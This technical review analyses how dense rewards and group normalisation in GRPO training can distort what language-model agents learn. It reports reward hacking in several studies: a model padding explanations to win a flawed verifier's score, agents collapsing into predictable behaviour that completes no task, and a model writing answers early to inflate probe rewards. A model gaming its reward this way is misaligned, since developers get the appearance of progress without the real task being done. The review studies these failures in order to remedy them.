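Outside mathematics and code, developers rarely know how far an outcome reward departs from what they want. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could calculate the difference. A model with 4 billion parameters explains why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request, and a program computes exactly which features of the request caused the decision. The researchers trained the model on scores from flawed checkers and recorded each response's exact score.

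One flawed checker tested whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three were decisive. After 150 steps, the checker's average score was 0.940, but true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised true faithfulness to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

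Exact shaping would not have helped, because the checker ranked some padded explanations above more faithful ones, and shaping preserves that ranking, as does PAR's transformation. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, and this one did so 21% of the time. Checkers whose errors left the ranking largely intact, including a language model acting as judge, did no harm. In all ten replication runs, the sufficiency checker led to lower faithfulness than the exact score did, by varying amounts.

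## How group normalisation changes the effect of dense rewards

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an advantage depends on how a reward compares with the others in its group, not on the absolute size of the difference. A dense reward with a small coefficient may therefore affect training as much as the outcome reward does. Whether this happens, and whether exact shaping still cancels, depends on where the dense reward enters the calculation.

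### Three places to add a dense reward

The simplest program normalises one total reward per response, in which case exact shaping cancels on every batch.

The process-supervision variant in *DeepSeekMath* pools the rewards of all steps across the group's responses. It subtracts the pool's mean from each step's reward, divides by the pool's standard deviation, and weights each token by the sum of the normalised rewards from its step onward. As in reward whitening, it subtracts the mean once per reward, so exact shaping no longer cancels when responses differ in their number of steps.

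Suppose two responses to the same prompt both fail, and the prompt has a potential of 0.5. The short response has two steps, each of which lowers the potential by 0.25. The long response has six steps, and only the last changes the potential, lowering it to zero. The shaping rewards sum to −0.5 in both. The eight step rewards average −0.125, so subtracting the mean adds 0.25 to the short response's total and 0.75 to the long one's. Dividing by the pool's standard deviation of 0.177 gives their first steps advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, so the update favours the longer response. A prompt potential of zero would remove this preference for length, but shaping would still change the standard deviation, which would change the weight of the outcome reward in groups that contain a success.

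A program can also normalise only the outcome rewards and add the dense reward to the advantage afterwards, as Kim and Yun did with their tactic rewards. The dense reward then keeps the size the developer chose. Exact shaping acts as a baseline if each token gets the sum of the shaping rewards from its step onward. If each token gets only its own step's shaping reward, the rewards no longer telescope, and the update can favour prefixes with high potential that lead to a bad outcome.

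The original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by the response's length. That length depends on tokens not yet generated, so even subtracting a baseline changes the expected update. Dividing by a constant instead avoids this.

### How a small bonus becomes a full-size advantage

The division matters most when all outcomes in a group are equal. The table shows groups of four responses, with one total reward per response.

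| Group | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four failures, no dense reward | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Four failures, small bonus | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Four failures, bonus ten times as large | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| One success, small bonus for the failures | 1, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 1.73, −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 |
| Four failures, exact shaping | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

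When a group contains a success, the small bonus barely affects the advantages. When every attempt in the group fails, a lead of 0.03 points produces an advantage of 1.34, more than three quarters of the advantage a lone success receives. Multiplying the bonus by ten also multiplies the standard deviation of such a group by ten, so the coefficient cancels. Exact shaping avoids the problem because it leaves the total rewards of the failed attempts equal.

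The division magnifies random differences in the same way. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's normalised update, and this bound doubles when the variance of the prompt's rewards halves. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division improved the quality and diversity of responses from models trained on reward-model scores, which are dense and noisy. It made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

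### Agents that learned to be predictable

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied what this amplification does to agents. Most of the experiments use ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks in at most 50 steps. A completed task earns 10 points and a failed one earns 0. At each step the agent also predicts features of its next observation, such as its location and the state of containers. Fixed rules compare the prediction with what the agent then observes and return a score Φₜ between 0 and 1. The added reward is

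λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1 in most runs.

Over an episode these rewards sum to λ(Φ_T − Φ₀), where Φ_T is the score of the last prediction. The sum is at most 0.1 in magnitude, so the reward looks safe compared with the 10 points for success.

Wang's inventory lists 74 training runs, three of them unfinished. He recorded 25 hashed predictions about them in a public file before the runs they covered had finished. Eleven runs kept this reward at a fixed strength, divided by the standard deviation and used no protective measure. All eleven collapsed, nine on ALFWorld and two on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These runs used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and groups of 4, 8 and 16 episodes. In a synthetic environment where success was already near chance, training stalled instead.

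With the 4-billion-parameter model, success in ALFWorld rose to 34% by update 25, then declined, reaching zero at update 85. The final policy predicted its next observation perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no task. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter policy, which Wang examined more closely, visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for a healthy policy, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. The title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that minimise surprise don't retreat to a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

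The collapse is self-reinforcing. Early in training most groups contain no success, so the prediction reward supplies most of the differences in reward within them. The update therefore favours predictable behaviour, which solves fewer tasks, so more groups end without a success. In the two runs where Wang tracked the share of groups without a success, it reached 100% and stayed there.

### When the coefficient cancels

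Wang's Proposition 1 describes a group in which every episode fails. Let sᵢ be the sum of the unscaled prediction rewards in episode i, and pᵢ the penalties for invalid actions, which cost 0.1 each. The advantage is then

[λ(sᵢ − s̄) − (pᵢ − p̄)] / (σ + ε),

where bars mark group means, σ is the standard deviation of the totals, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the prediction reward dominates the spread, meaning that λσₛ is much larger than both σₚ and ε, this approaches (sᵢ − s̄)/σₛ, and λ disappears.

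The result therefore holds only if the prediction reward varies much more within a group than the penalties do. If the penalties vary much more, the advantage approaches −(pᵢ − p̄)/σₚ, which doesn't contain λ either, but the prediction reward then has no influence. If the two have similar spreads, λ still affects the advantage.

Wang tested the coefficient λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in groups without a success were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2. All three runs collapsed, ending at success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. This test alone cannot establish the premise, because a group dominated by penalties would also show no effect of λ, and the runs did not log the two spreads separately. The better evidence is that ordinary GRPO runs with the same penalty never collapsed, whereas adding the prediction reward caused collapse.

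Wang's program produces advantages of 7 or 9 because it treats each step as a separate sample and normalises it against every step of every episode in the group. This can involve up to 200 values, which raises the largest advantage his formula allows to about 14, from 1.5 for a group of four totals. Unlike the DeepSeekMath variant, the program does not add up the normalised rewards of later steps after normalising.

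Removing the division but still subtracting the mean prevented the collapse. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 ALFWorld games, with several figures where Wang evaluated more than one run.

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Mean and standard deviation | 42.9, 40.7, 48.6 |
| Yes | Mean and standard deviation | 0.7, 0.0 |
| Yes | Mean only | 52.9 |
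| No | Mean only | 57.9 |
| Yes | Mean and standard deviation, groups without a success dropped | 40.7 |
| Yes | Each reward normalised separately | 27.9, 32.1 |

The prediction reward had no measurable benefit even where it did no harm, since the mean-only run without it scored 5 points higher than the one with it, a gap within the margin of error. Wang calls dropping groups that contain no success a partial rescue, because the run that did this finished about 10 points below ordinary GRPO in the smaller evaluations during training. On the 140 games, the gap to the matching run is only 2 points.

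Results with other algorithms also suggest that the division causes the collapse. PPO, RLOO and a method that normalises across the whole batch all trained with the prediction reward without collapsing, while a variant of GRPO with finer groups, which keeps the division, collapsed. Removing the division after a policy had already collapsed did not help, and success stayed at zero for another 50 updates because no group contained a success to learn from.

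Wang, an independent researcher, wrote this preprint alone. He used models from one family, trained them with a quarter of the usual budget for ALFWorld, and ran most of the tests of the mechanism only once. One of his registered predictions was that weaker models would collapse earlier, but the 8-billion-parameter model reached zero before the 4-billion one.

### Policy dependence does not explain the collapse

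The potential Φ is a function of the full transcript. The transcript contains both the policy's prediction and the observation that follows it, and fixed rules compare them, so two policies that produce the same transcript get the same scores. A new policy visits different states but does not change the potential of any of them. This contradicts Wang's argument that the 1999 theorem does not apply because the potential scores the policy's own predictions and therefore depends on the policy.

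The reward breaks the constant-sum condition because the score of the last prediction differs between episodes and the program never sets the final potential to zero. This violation is too small to explain the collapse. The sums for any two episodes differ by at most 0.2, while success earns 10 points. If we ignore the invalid-action penalty, a policy that is optimal for the summed reward therefore has a success rate at most 2 percentage points below the best possible.

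The larger fault is that the program never sums the rewards over each episode. The score Φₜ₋₁ already exists at step t, so subtracting it works like a baseline. This leaves a reward for the accuracy of each new prediction, without the matching deduction at the next step. The division in group normalisation then scales this reward up to full size wherever no episode succeeds. Setting the final potential to zero would not fix this by itself. If the initial and final potentials were both zero and each episode received one total reward, the prediction reward would cancel exactly and could not cause the collapse. None of the 74 runs tests that combination.

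### A length penalty among wrong answers

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found the same amplification with a simpler reward on mathematics problems:

r = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × min(length/512, 1), with length in characters.

At λ = 0.3, right answers score between 0.7 and 1 and wrong ones between −0.3 and 0. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so without a KL penalty the best policy still answers correctly, as briefly as it can. But in a group of only wrong answers, the shortest gets the highest advantage. Yu calls these "phantom advantages" because they carry no information about correctness.

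*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three methods by what each does with the standard deviation of a group's rewards: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. With a right-or-wrong reward, DAPO's rule removes every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. If a developer adds a length penalty to the reward before applying the rule, groups whose answers are all wrong have a nonzero standard deviation and are kept.

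Yu trained Qwen2.5 models for 40 updates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. The table shows final accuracy in percent. Each cell in the first row is an average of four runs, and each cell in the other rows is from a single run.

| Algorithm | Model and task | No filter | Filter on the penalised score | Filter on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 8.0 | 4.0 | 75.4 |
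| No division | 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.8 | 74.7 | 73.8 |
| GRPO | 7 billion, MATH | 0 | 0 | 64.7 |
| No division | 7 billion, MATH | 67.5 | 63.9 | 66.5 |

The smaller model started at about 71.5% accuracy on GSM8K. In the runs that collapsed, its responses shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens, too short for a worked solution. Lowering λ to 0.1 did not prevent the collapse, and accuracy ended at 5.5% without a filter and 3.3% with the filter on the penalised score. Shortening wrong answers to almost nothing could not make them correct, so these updates also reduced the number of successes in later groups.

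Yu repeated the comparison in an existing DAPO training program, changing only the quantity used to filter groups. With filtering on correctness, enough groups were discarded to require replacements in 29 of 40 updates, and training ended at 76.3%. With filtering on the penalised score, no replacements were ever required, and training ended at 16.0% without any error or warning.

Amplification was not always harmful. When Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, accuracy stayed between 73.6% and 75.4%. Accuracy also held up when wrong answers scored better for stating their result in the expected format. The model may have kept its accuracy because longer or better-formatted wrong answers still contain an attempt at a solution. These are single runs of 40 updates, so harm could still appear with longer training.

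### The case for dividing

With a right-or-wrong reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation can speed up learning. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, under simplifying assumptions, the reward's variance limits how sharply the gradient for a prompt can change. This variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on the prompt. A larger step is safe when the variance is small. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the step larger for those prompts, so GRPO in effect uses a separate step size for each prompt.

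The proof assumes a simple policy model, exact gradients, and prompts whose gradients don't interfere with one another. Under these assumptions, GRPO is guaranteed to progress faster than training that doesn't divide by the standard deviation if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and updates, is below 0.4. A prompt's standard deviation is 0.4 when its success rate is 20% or 80%, so the condition holds when most prompts have success rates below 20% or above 80%. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average was about 0.19 by the end.

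Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. After 300 updates, dividing per prompt gave training accuracy about 3 points higher on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training problems, the final differences between normalisation schemes were no larger than the variation between runs. They also found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly independent at first but became more coupled during training, which weakens the proof's assumption.

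This is consistent with the collapses, because a dense reward changes what the standard deviation measures. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives GRPO's update as the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers, so the update fades as a group approaches all right or all wrong. Among failures with a small bonus, the gradient and the standard deviation both shrink in proportion to λ, so dividing one by the other gives an update that does not fade. The standard deviation then measures the spread of the bonus, not how hard the prompt is.

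Even without a dense reward, the division changes more than the speed of learning. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division weights each prompt by a factor that depends on the current policy and the sampled responses, so the expected update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward that includes a bonus for answers that differ from others in the group. With this reward, the division moved the mix of answers at which training settles by up to 0.19, and policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the calculated mix.

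### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem with GRPO. If a group has two responses, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the second group contains a response that met both goals. GDPO normalises correctness and format separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sums across the whole batch.

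In tool-use tests averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and produced the correct format 80.7% of the time, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the larger reward may have outweighed the smaller one. Removing the division is therefore risky when a developer wants the model to learn from the smaller reward.

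Normalising the correctness and dense rewards separately still amplifies the dense reward in groups where every response fails. The correctness part is zero in such a group, and dividing the dense part by its standard deviation scales it up to a standard deviation of 1. Applying a weight such as 0.1 after the division limits its effect, but the final normalisation across the batch can undo this. If every group in the batch fails, the weighted advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1, and dividing by it cancels the weight.

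Wang's runs with separate normalisation capped the prediction reward's contribution at λ. They did not collapse, but they ended 9 to 15 points below the matching runs without the prediction reward. He attributes this to the division in the normalisation, which keeps stretching small differences up to the cap. The prediction reward's strength relative to the success reward may also have mattered, because the cap limits the former while normalisation shrinks the 10 points given for success.

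### Remedies that restore invariance and remedies that limit damage

Most of these remedies reduce the force of a bonus that still violates the constant-sum condition.

| Remedy | Effect in groups without a success | Does the bonus still change the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean but don't divide | The bonus keeps its chosen size | Yes |
| Drop groups whose outcomes are all equal | The bonus has no effect | Yes, through the remaining groups |
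| Give the bonus only to right answers | The bonus is zero | Yes, among right answers |
| Normalise each reward separately | The bonus counts up to its weight, unless batch normalisation enlarges it | Yes |
| Exact shaping, one normalised total per response | The shaping cancels | No |
| Normalise outcomes alone, then add exact shaping summed from each step onward | The shaping acts as a baseline | No, if the loss doesn't divide by response length |

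Liu and colleagues rewarded responses for staying under 4,000 tokens only if they were correct. Compared with rewarding all short responses, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7% on the AIME competition problems, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. The bonus no longer distinguishes between wrong answers, but in a group where every answer is right, dividing by the group's standard deviation can still scale a small preference for brevity up to full size.

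Neither form of exact shaping can give the model a direction to learn in when every attempt in a group fails, although developers often add dense rewards for that purpose.

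## Progress rewards for agents that keep the final potential

Designers of long agent tasks sometimes have a good reason to give up invariance. If an agent completes a task with probability p, all G independent attempts in a GRPO group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, this probability is 66% for p = 0.05 and 92% for p = 0.01. GRPO learns nothing from these failed groups when the only reward is for the outcome.

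At p = 0.05, increasing the group size from 8 to 24 attempts reduces the share of groups in which every attempt fails from 66% to 29%, but triples the computation. No group size helps with a task that the agent never completes. A program can also drop the failed groups and sample replacements, but it then discards most of its attempts on hard tasks. Even when one attempt in a group succeeds, all the failures get the same negative advantage, whether they were nearly finished or had barely started.

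Exact shaping can't fix this, because in GRPO it either cancels or acts only as a baseline. An agent can learn from a group of failures only if its objective scores some of them higher than others.

### How TEV measures progress

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, chose such an objective deliberately. They built 1,170 tasks in which an agent works on files through a command line, in areas such as data engineering, mathematics and security. In one task, the agent has to turn six months of messy retail records into a clean database. A program generates this task in four steps:

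1. It creates a complete and correct set of customers, products and transactions. This hidden specification later serves as the answer key.
2. It lays out the work as a graph of stages, which records what each stage depends on. For example, the agent has to reconcile the sales records before it can load them, and load them before it can compute totals.
3. It writes the correct data to files and damages them in ways that it records, for instance by duplicating or deleting records.
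4. It gives the agent the damaged files and written instructions, and keeps the answer key hidden.

After every turn, a scoring program compares the agent's files with the answer key at several checkpoints based on the graph. Each checkpoint v has a weight w_v, and the weights sum to 1. The potential is

Φ(s) = Σ w_v × (lowest score among v and everything v depends on),

where every score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three checkpoints depend on one another in a chain, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.9. The last one counts only as 0.5, because it rests on half-finished work, so Φ = 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.6.

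The potential Φ is 0 for the untouched files and reaches 1 exactly when a separate pass-or-fail checker would accept the files. Hu and colleagues admitted a task only if 14 known tricks, such as handing in empty output or a copy of the input, all scored zero. An agent could still discover a trick not on this list during training.

### Why the workspace is not the full history

An agent's state is usually the whole transcript, but the potential in TEV depends only on the current files in the workspace. Two agents that reach the same files through different steps therefore have the same potential.

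Unlike a transcript, a workspace can return to an earlier state. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.1 for every checkpoint it completes and loses nothing for destroying one. This reward is potential-based if the state is the transcript, but not if it is the workspace, because the agent could collect it repeatedly by deleting a table and rebuilding it. If the reward is instead the change in Φ, deleting the table subtracts as much reward as rebuilding it adds.

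A potential Φ computed from the workspace leaves out much of what determines the chance of success, such as which files the agent has read and how many tokens it has left. An agent with Φ = 0.9 and 50,000 tokens left has a much better chance than one with the same files and 500 tokens. Φ therefore measures completed work and may be a poor estimate of the probability of success.

Submitting the work doesn't change the files, so a potential computed from the files alone can't drop to zero when the episode ends. To make the shaping exact, a developer would have to add a marker for finished episodes to the state and set Φ to zero whenever the marker is present.

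### Ranking attempts and ranking policies

TEV keeps the final value instead. Each turn earns 0.25 times the change in Φ, and since Φ starts at zero, an attempt earns

R = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final workspace).

Hu and colleagues say that keeping the final potential deliberately changes the objective, and that setting it to zero would make all failures equal again. Training weights each turn by its reward-to-go minus the group's average reward-to-go at the same turn number. The reward-to-go at turn t includes the term 0.25 × [Φ(final workspace) − Φ(workspace before turn t)]. The potential before the turn is a baseline, so only the final potential affects the objective.

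A passing attempt always earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no single attempt can gain by giving up a pass for partial progress. If some policy can pass every time, the set of optimal policies also stays the same, because only a policy that always passes averages 1.25. This depends on every passing attempt having the same final potential and on training without a KL penalty.

However, the ranking of policies that sometimes fail can change. The table compares pairs of policies whose pass rates differ by 10 percentage points. In each pair, the policy with the higher pass rate makes no progress when it fails, while the other reaches Φ = 0.9 whenever it fails.

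| Higher pass rate, no progress in failures | Average reward | Lower pass rate, Φ = 0.9 in failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 0% | 0.225 |
| 40% | 0.500 | 30% | 0.533 |
| 90% | 1.125 | 80% | 1.045 |

In the first pair, a policy that never completes the task earns more reward than one that completes it a tenth of the time. In the last pair, the more successful policy earns more, because failures are too rare for the reward from partial progress to outweigh the difference in completion rate.

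Hu and colleagues derive a limit on such reversals. If the less successful policy passes with probability p₁, it can earn more reward only if the gap in pass rates is below 0.2 × (1 − p₁). This limit is 20 percentage points when p₁ is zero and 2 points when p₁ is 90%. The distortion is largest when the agent can't yet solve the task reliably, which is also when a developer most needs a progress reward. The distortion does no lasting harm if the policy that reaches 0.9 can learn the remaining stage. If that policy's approach can't be completed, training may reinforce it and abandon a rarer approach that works.

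According to the appendix, this is a problem for stochastic policies, while a deterministic policy that maximises one objective also maximises the other. That holds for a single task that the policy can solve, but one network has to handle many tasks. Suppose one deterministic policy solves two tasks out of ten and makes no progress on the rest, while another solves one and reaches Φ = 0.9 on the other nine. Their average rewards are 0.25 and about 0.33, so the policy that solves fewer tasks gets the higher average reward.

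A smaller coefficient would narrow the range of possible reversals, but it may not weaken the progress reward in groups where every attempt fails. If the program divides by the group's standard deviation, the coefficient cancels in these groups. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Wang's collapsed agents, arguing that their reward is safe only because Φ measures real progress. However, in their training recipe they mention subtracting the group average but not dividing. Without division, a smaller coefficient would also shrink the updates from failed groups.

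### What the TEV runs show

To check that the potential distinguishes between failed attempts, Hu and colleagues tested an untrained 27-billion-parameter model and its trained successor on 12 versions of the retail task. Each model attempted each version eight times. None of the 192 attempts passed, so all 24 groups of eight would have been useless for training with an outcome reward, but the final potentials differed within every group.

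In one group, the agent built a complete database in one attempt but ran out of tokens before submitting it. That attempt earned 0.25, the highest reward in the group, so the update would reinforce the work that built the database. But no attempt in the group earned the additional point for a correct submission, so the update could not teach the agent that submitting would have raised the reward to 1.25.

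The main training run started from Qwen3.8-27B. On 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, the share of attempts that passed rose from 12% to 16%. The number of tasks solved at least once in five attempts rose from three (17%) to five (28%). This equals the best-of-five result of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, though both of those models pass 28% of single attempts. On selected tasks from two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at the command line, the pass rate rose from 9% to 14% on one version and from 4% to 10% on the other.

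These gains combine the effects of new tasks and a new reward. An ablation with Qwen3.5-9B changes only the reward. The graded score gives partial credit and lies between 0 and 1.

| Reward in training | Average graded score | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once in five attempts | GPU-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | n/a |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
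| Change in Φ, averages by turn number | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |
| Change in Φ, one average per group | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Φ itself at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |

Training on the new tasks with the outcome reward alone produced no measurable improvement. The progress reward raised the graded score by 0.04, but the difference between 6% and 11% is one task out of 18. The saving in computation is clearer. The program discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples others until it has enough, which it probably had to do far less often with the progress reward.

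Hu and colleagues argue that any harm from the changed objective would have lowered the pass rates, which did not fall. But we would also expect a higher graded score and an almost unchanged pass rate if the agent had mainly learned to complete more stages. The coefficient was 0.25 in every run, so the experiments don't show whether a smaller bonus would have led to more passes.

In the last row of the table, the reward is the agent's current potential instead of the change in potential. Hu and colleagues report that this made attempts longer and that the agent ran out of tokens before submitting in more of them.

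### A potential based on the agent's own answer

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. These models can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image, then reason about the result. A crop may reveal the detail needed to answer the question, but it may also mislead a model that already had the right answer.

To measure the value of a crop, the program interrupts the model just before the call and makes it give an answer, a₁. It does the same after the model has seen the new image and reasoned about it, which gives a₂. If r is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, the reward for the call is

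Δ = r(a₂) − r(a₁).

The potential is therefore the outcome reward of a forced answer, and neither the first nor the last potential in the sum meets the theorem's conditions. The final potential r(a₂) is not zero and should normally match the score of the final answer, so the outcome counts twice. The starting potential r(a₁) is measured after the model's initial reasoning rather than at the prompt, so the model can influence it.

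This second fault gives the model an incentive to be wrong before using the tool. Suppose all four responses in a group end with the right answer, but one of them had the wrong answer before its crop. The values of Δ are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which become advantages of 1.73 for that response and −0.58 for the others. The program multiplies these advantages by 0.15 and applies them to every token, including those before the call. So it reinforces the reasoning that led to the wrong first answer, and the outcome reward doesn't counteract this because all four final answers are right.

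Feng and colleagues prove that a model can't raise Δ by writing its answer early, because the same answer then appears in both probes and cancels. The proof doesn't rule out raising Δ by making only the first answer worse. Applying Δ only to the tokens after the first probe would remove the incentive to do this, since r(a₁) would then be a baseline.

The paper's appendix states the 1999 theorem correctly, including the zero terminal potential, and uses it to justify the reward. It calls this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because the program normalises the reward over whole responses and because the probe only approximates the value of a state. But an inaccurate probe would be harmless in exact shaping. The more basic reasons that invariance is not guaranteed are the two potentials at the ends of the sum. The program also switches off the tool reward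 when Δ is negative, so gains and losses no longer balance. In those cases, it applies the outcome penalty only to the code and the reasoning after it.

Unlike the potential in TEV, this potential gives little information about groups in which every final answer is wrong. In such groups, Δ is normally zero or negative, and it can't show which answer came closest to being correct.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model, TACO averaged 68.1% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best of eight other image agents of similar size. On five of these, the full method scored 72.0%. Replacing the difference with the sum r(a₁) + r(a₂) lowered the score to 67.5%, and the model learned to write its answer early, which increased the reward for both probes. Giving the outcome advantage to every token lowered the score from 72.0% to 70.0%. Ordinary GRPO was compared with TACO only in the training curves,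 where its accuracy was lower, so the benchmark results do not measure how much the tool reward adds to an outcome reward.

### Token rewards from a copy with written advice

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives its dense reward from a frozen copy of the policy that is given a written guide to the type of task. The agent first attempts the task without help. The copy then computes the log-probability of every token the agent wrote. The method subtracts the turn's average from each log-probability and divides by a measure of spread. Tokens to which the copy assigns a higher log-probability than the turn's average get a positive reward, and the others get a negative one.

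The rewards in each turn sum to zero, so they also sum to zero over the episode and satisfy the constant-sum condition. Zhang and colleagues show that the rewards in any sampled turn are differences of a potential that starts and ends at zero. This potential is the running sum of the rewards. It isn't a function of the prefix alone, because the turn's average depends on later tokens. They don't claim invariance, which they note would require a fixed potential.

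The program doesn't add up the rewards, because they would cancel. It computes the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome, then adds each token's own reward, standardised within the group and multiplied by η (0.1 in the main household-task run). No later reward offsets this term, so it changes what the agent learns. It pushes the agent towards tokens to which the advised copy assigns high probability, even in groups where every attempt fails.

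That is not quite the same as following the advice. Suppose the agent chooses action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, and the guide changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The guide raises the probability of B, but A still has the higher log-probability under the guide (−0.51 against −0.92), so the update makes A even more likely if the rest of the turn is equally predictable. Rewarding the change in log-probability, which is −0.41 for A and 1.39 for B, would make B more likely instead.

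The method also includes a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that is meant to weaken the copy's influence when its confidence doesn't correlate with success. In the version for GRPO, all attempts at the same task share one gate value. Standardising the rewards over those attempts divides the gate out, just as it removes the coefficient of a small bonus in a group of failures. According to the paper's formulas, the gate therefore has no effect in the main run on household tasks. The gate can have an effect with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps, because its value can then differ between steps of the same task.

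The table shows success rates (%) on ALFWorld's household tasks and in the WebShop simulation after 150 updates. SDAR is an earlier method that trains on the same kind of advice through a separate loss.

| Model | Task | GRPO | SDAR | Self-distilled shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ALFWorld | 75.0 | 84.4 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | WebShop | 63.3 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 81.2 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
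| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 72.6 | 82.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ALFWorld | 46.1 | 53.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WebShop | 38.3 | 58.6 | 65.6 |

The gains are large on ALFWorld, where episodes run for up to 50 turns. They are less certain on questions that the agent answers with a search tool in at most four turns. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 45.0% on these questions for the 3-billion-parameter model, ahead of the best earlier method at 44.6%. But the scores they list for the seven datasets average 44.1%, which would put their method below the earlier one.

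The comparison with GRPO on ALFWorld is not fully controlled either, because the main run also used an entropy bonus and different clipping limits, and Zhang and colleagues chose the normalisation separately for each benchmark. A series of runs with GiGPO is a closer comparison. After 150 updates, success was 82.8% with GiGPO alone, 87.5% with the token rewards added and 89.8% with the gate as well. By 300 updates the gap had narrowed. Success over the last three evaluations averaged 93.0% for GiGPO alone and 94.3% for the full method, and both had reached the same peak of 96.9%. The token rewards therefore seem mainly to have made learning with GiGPO faster.
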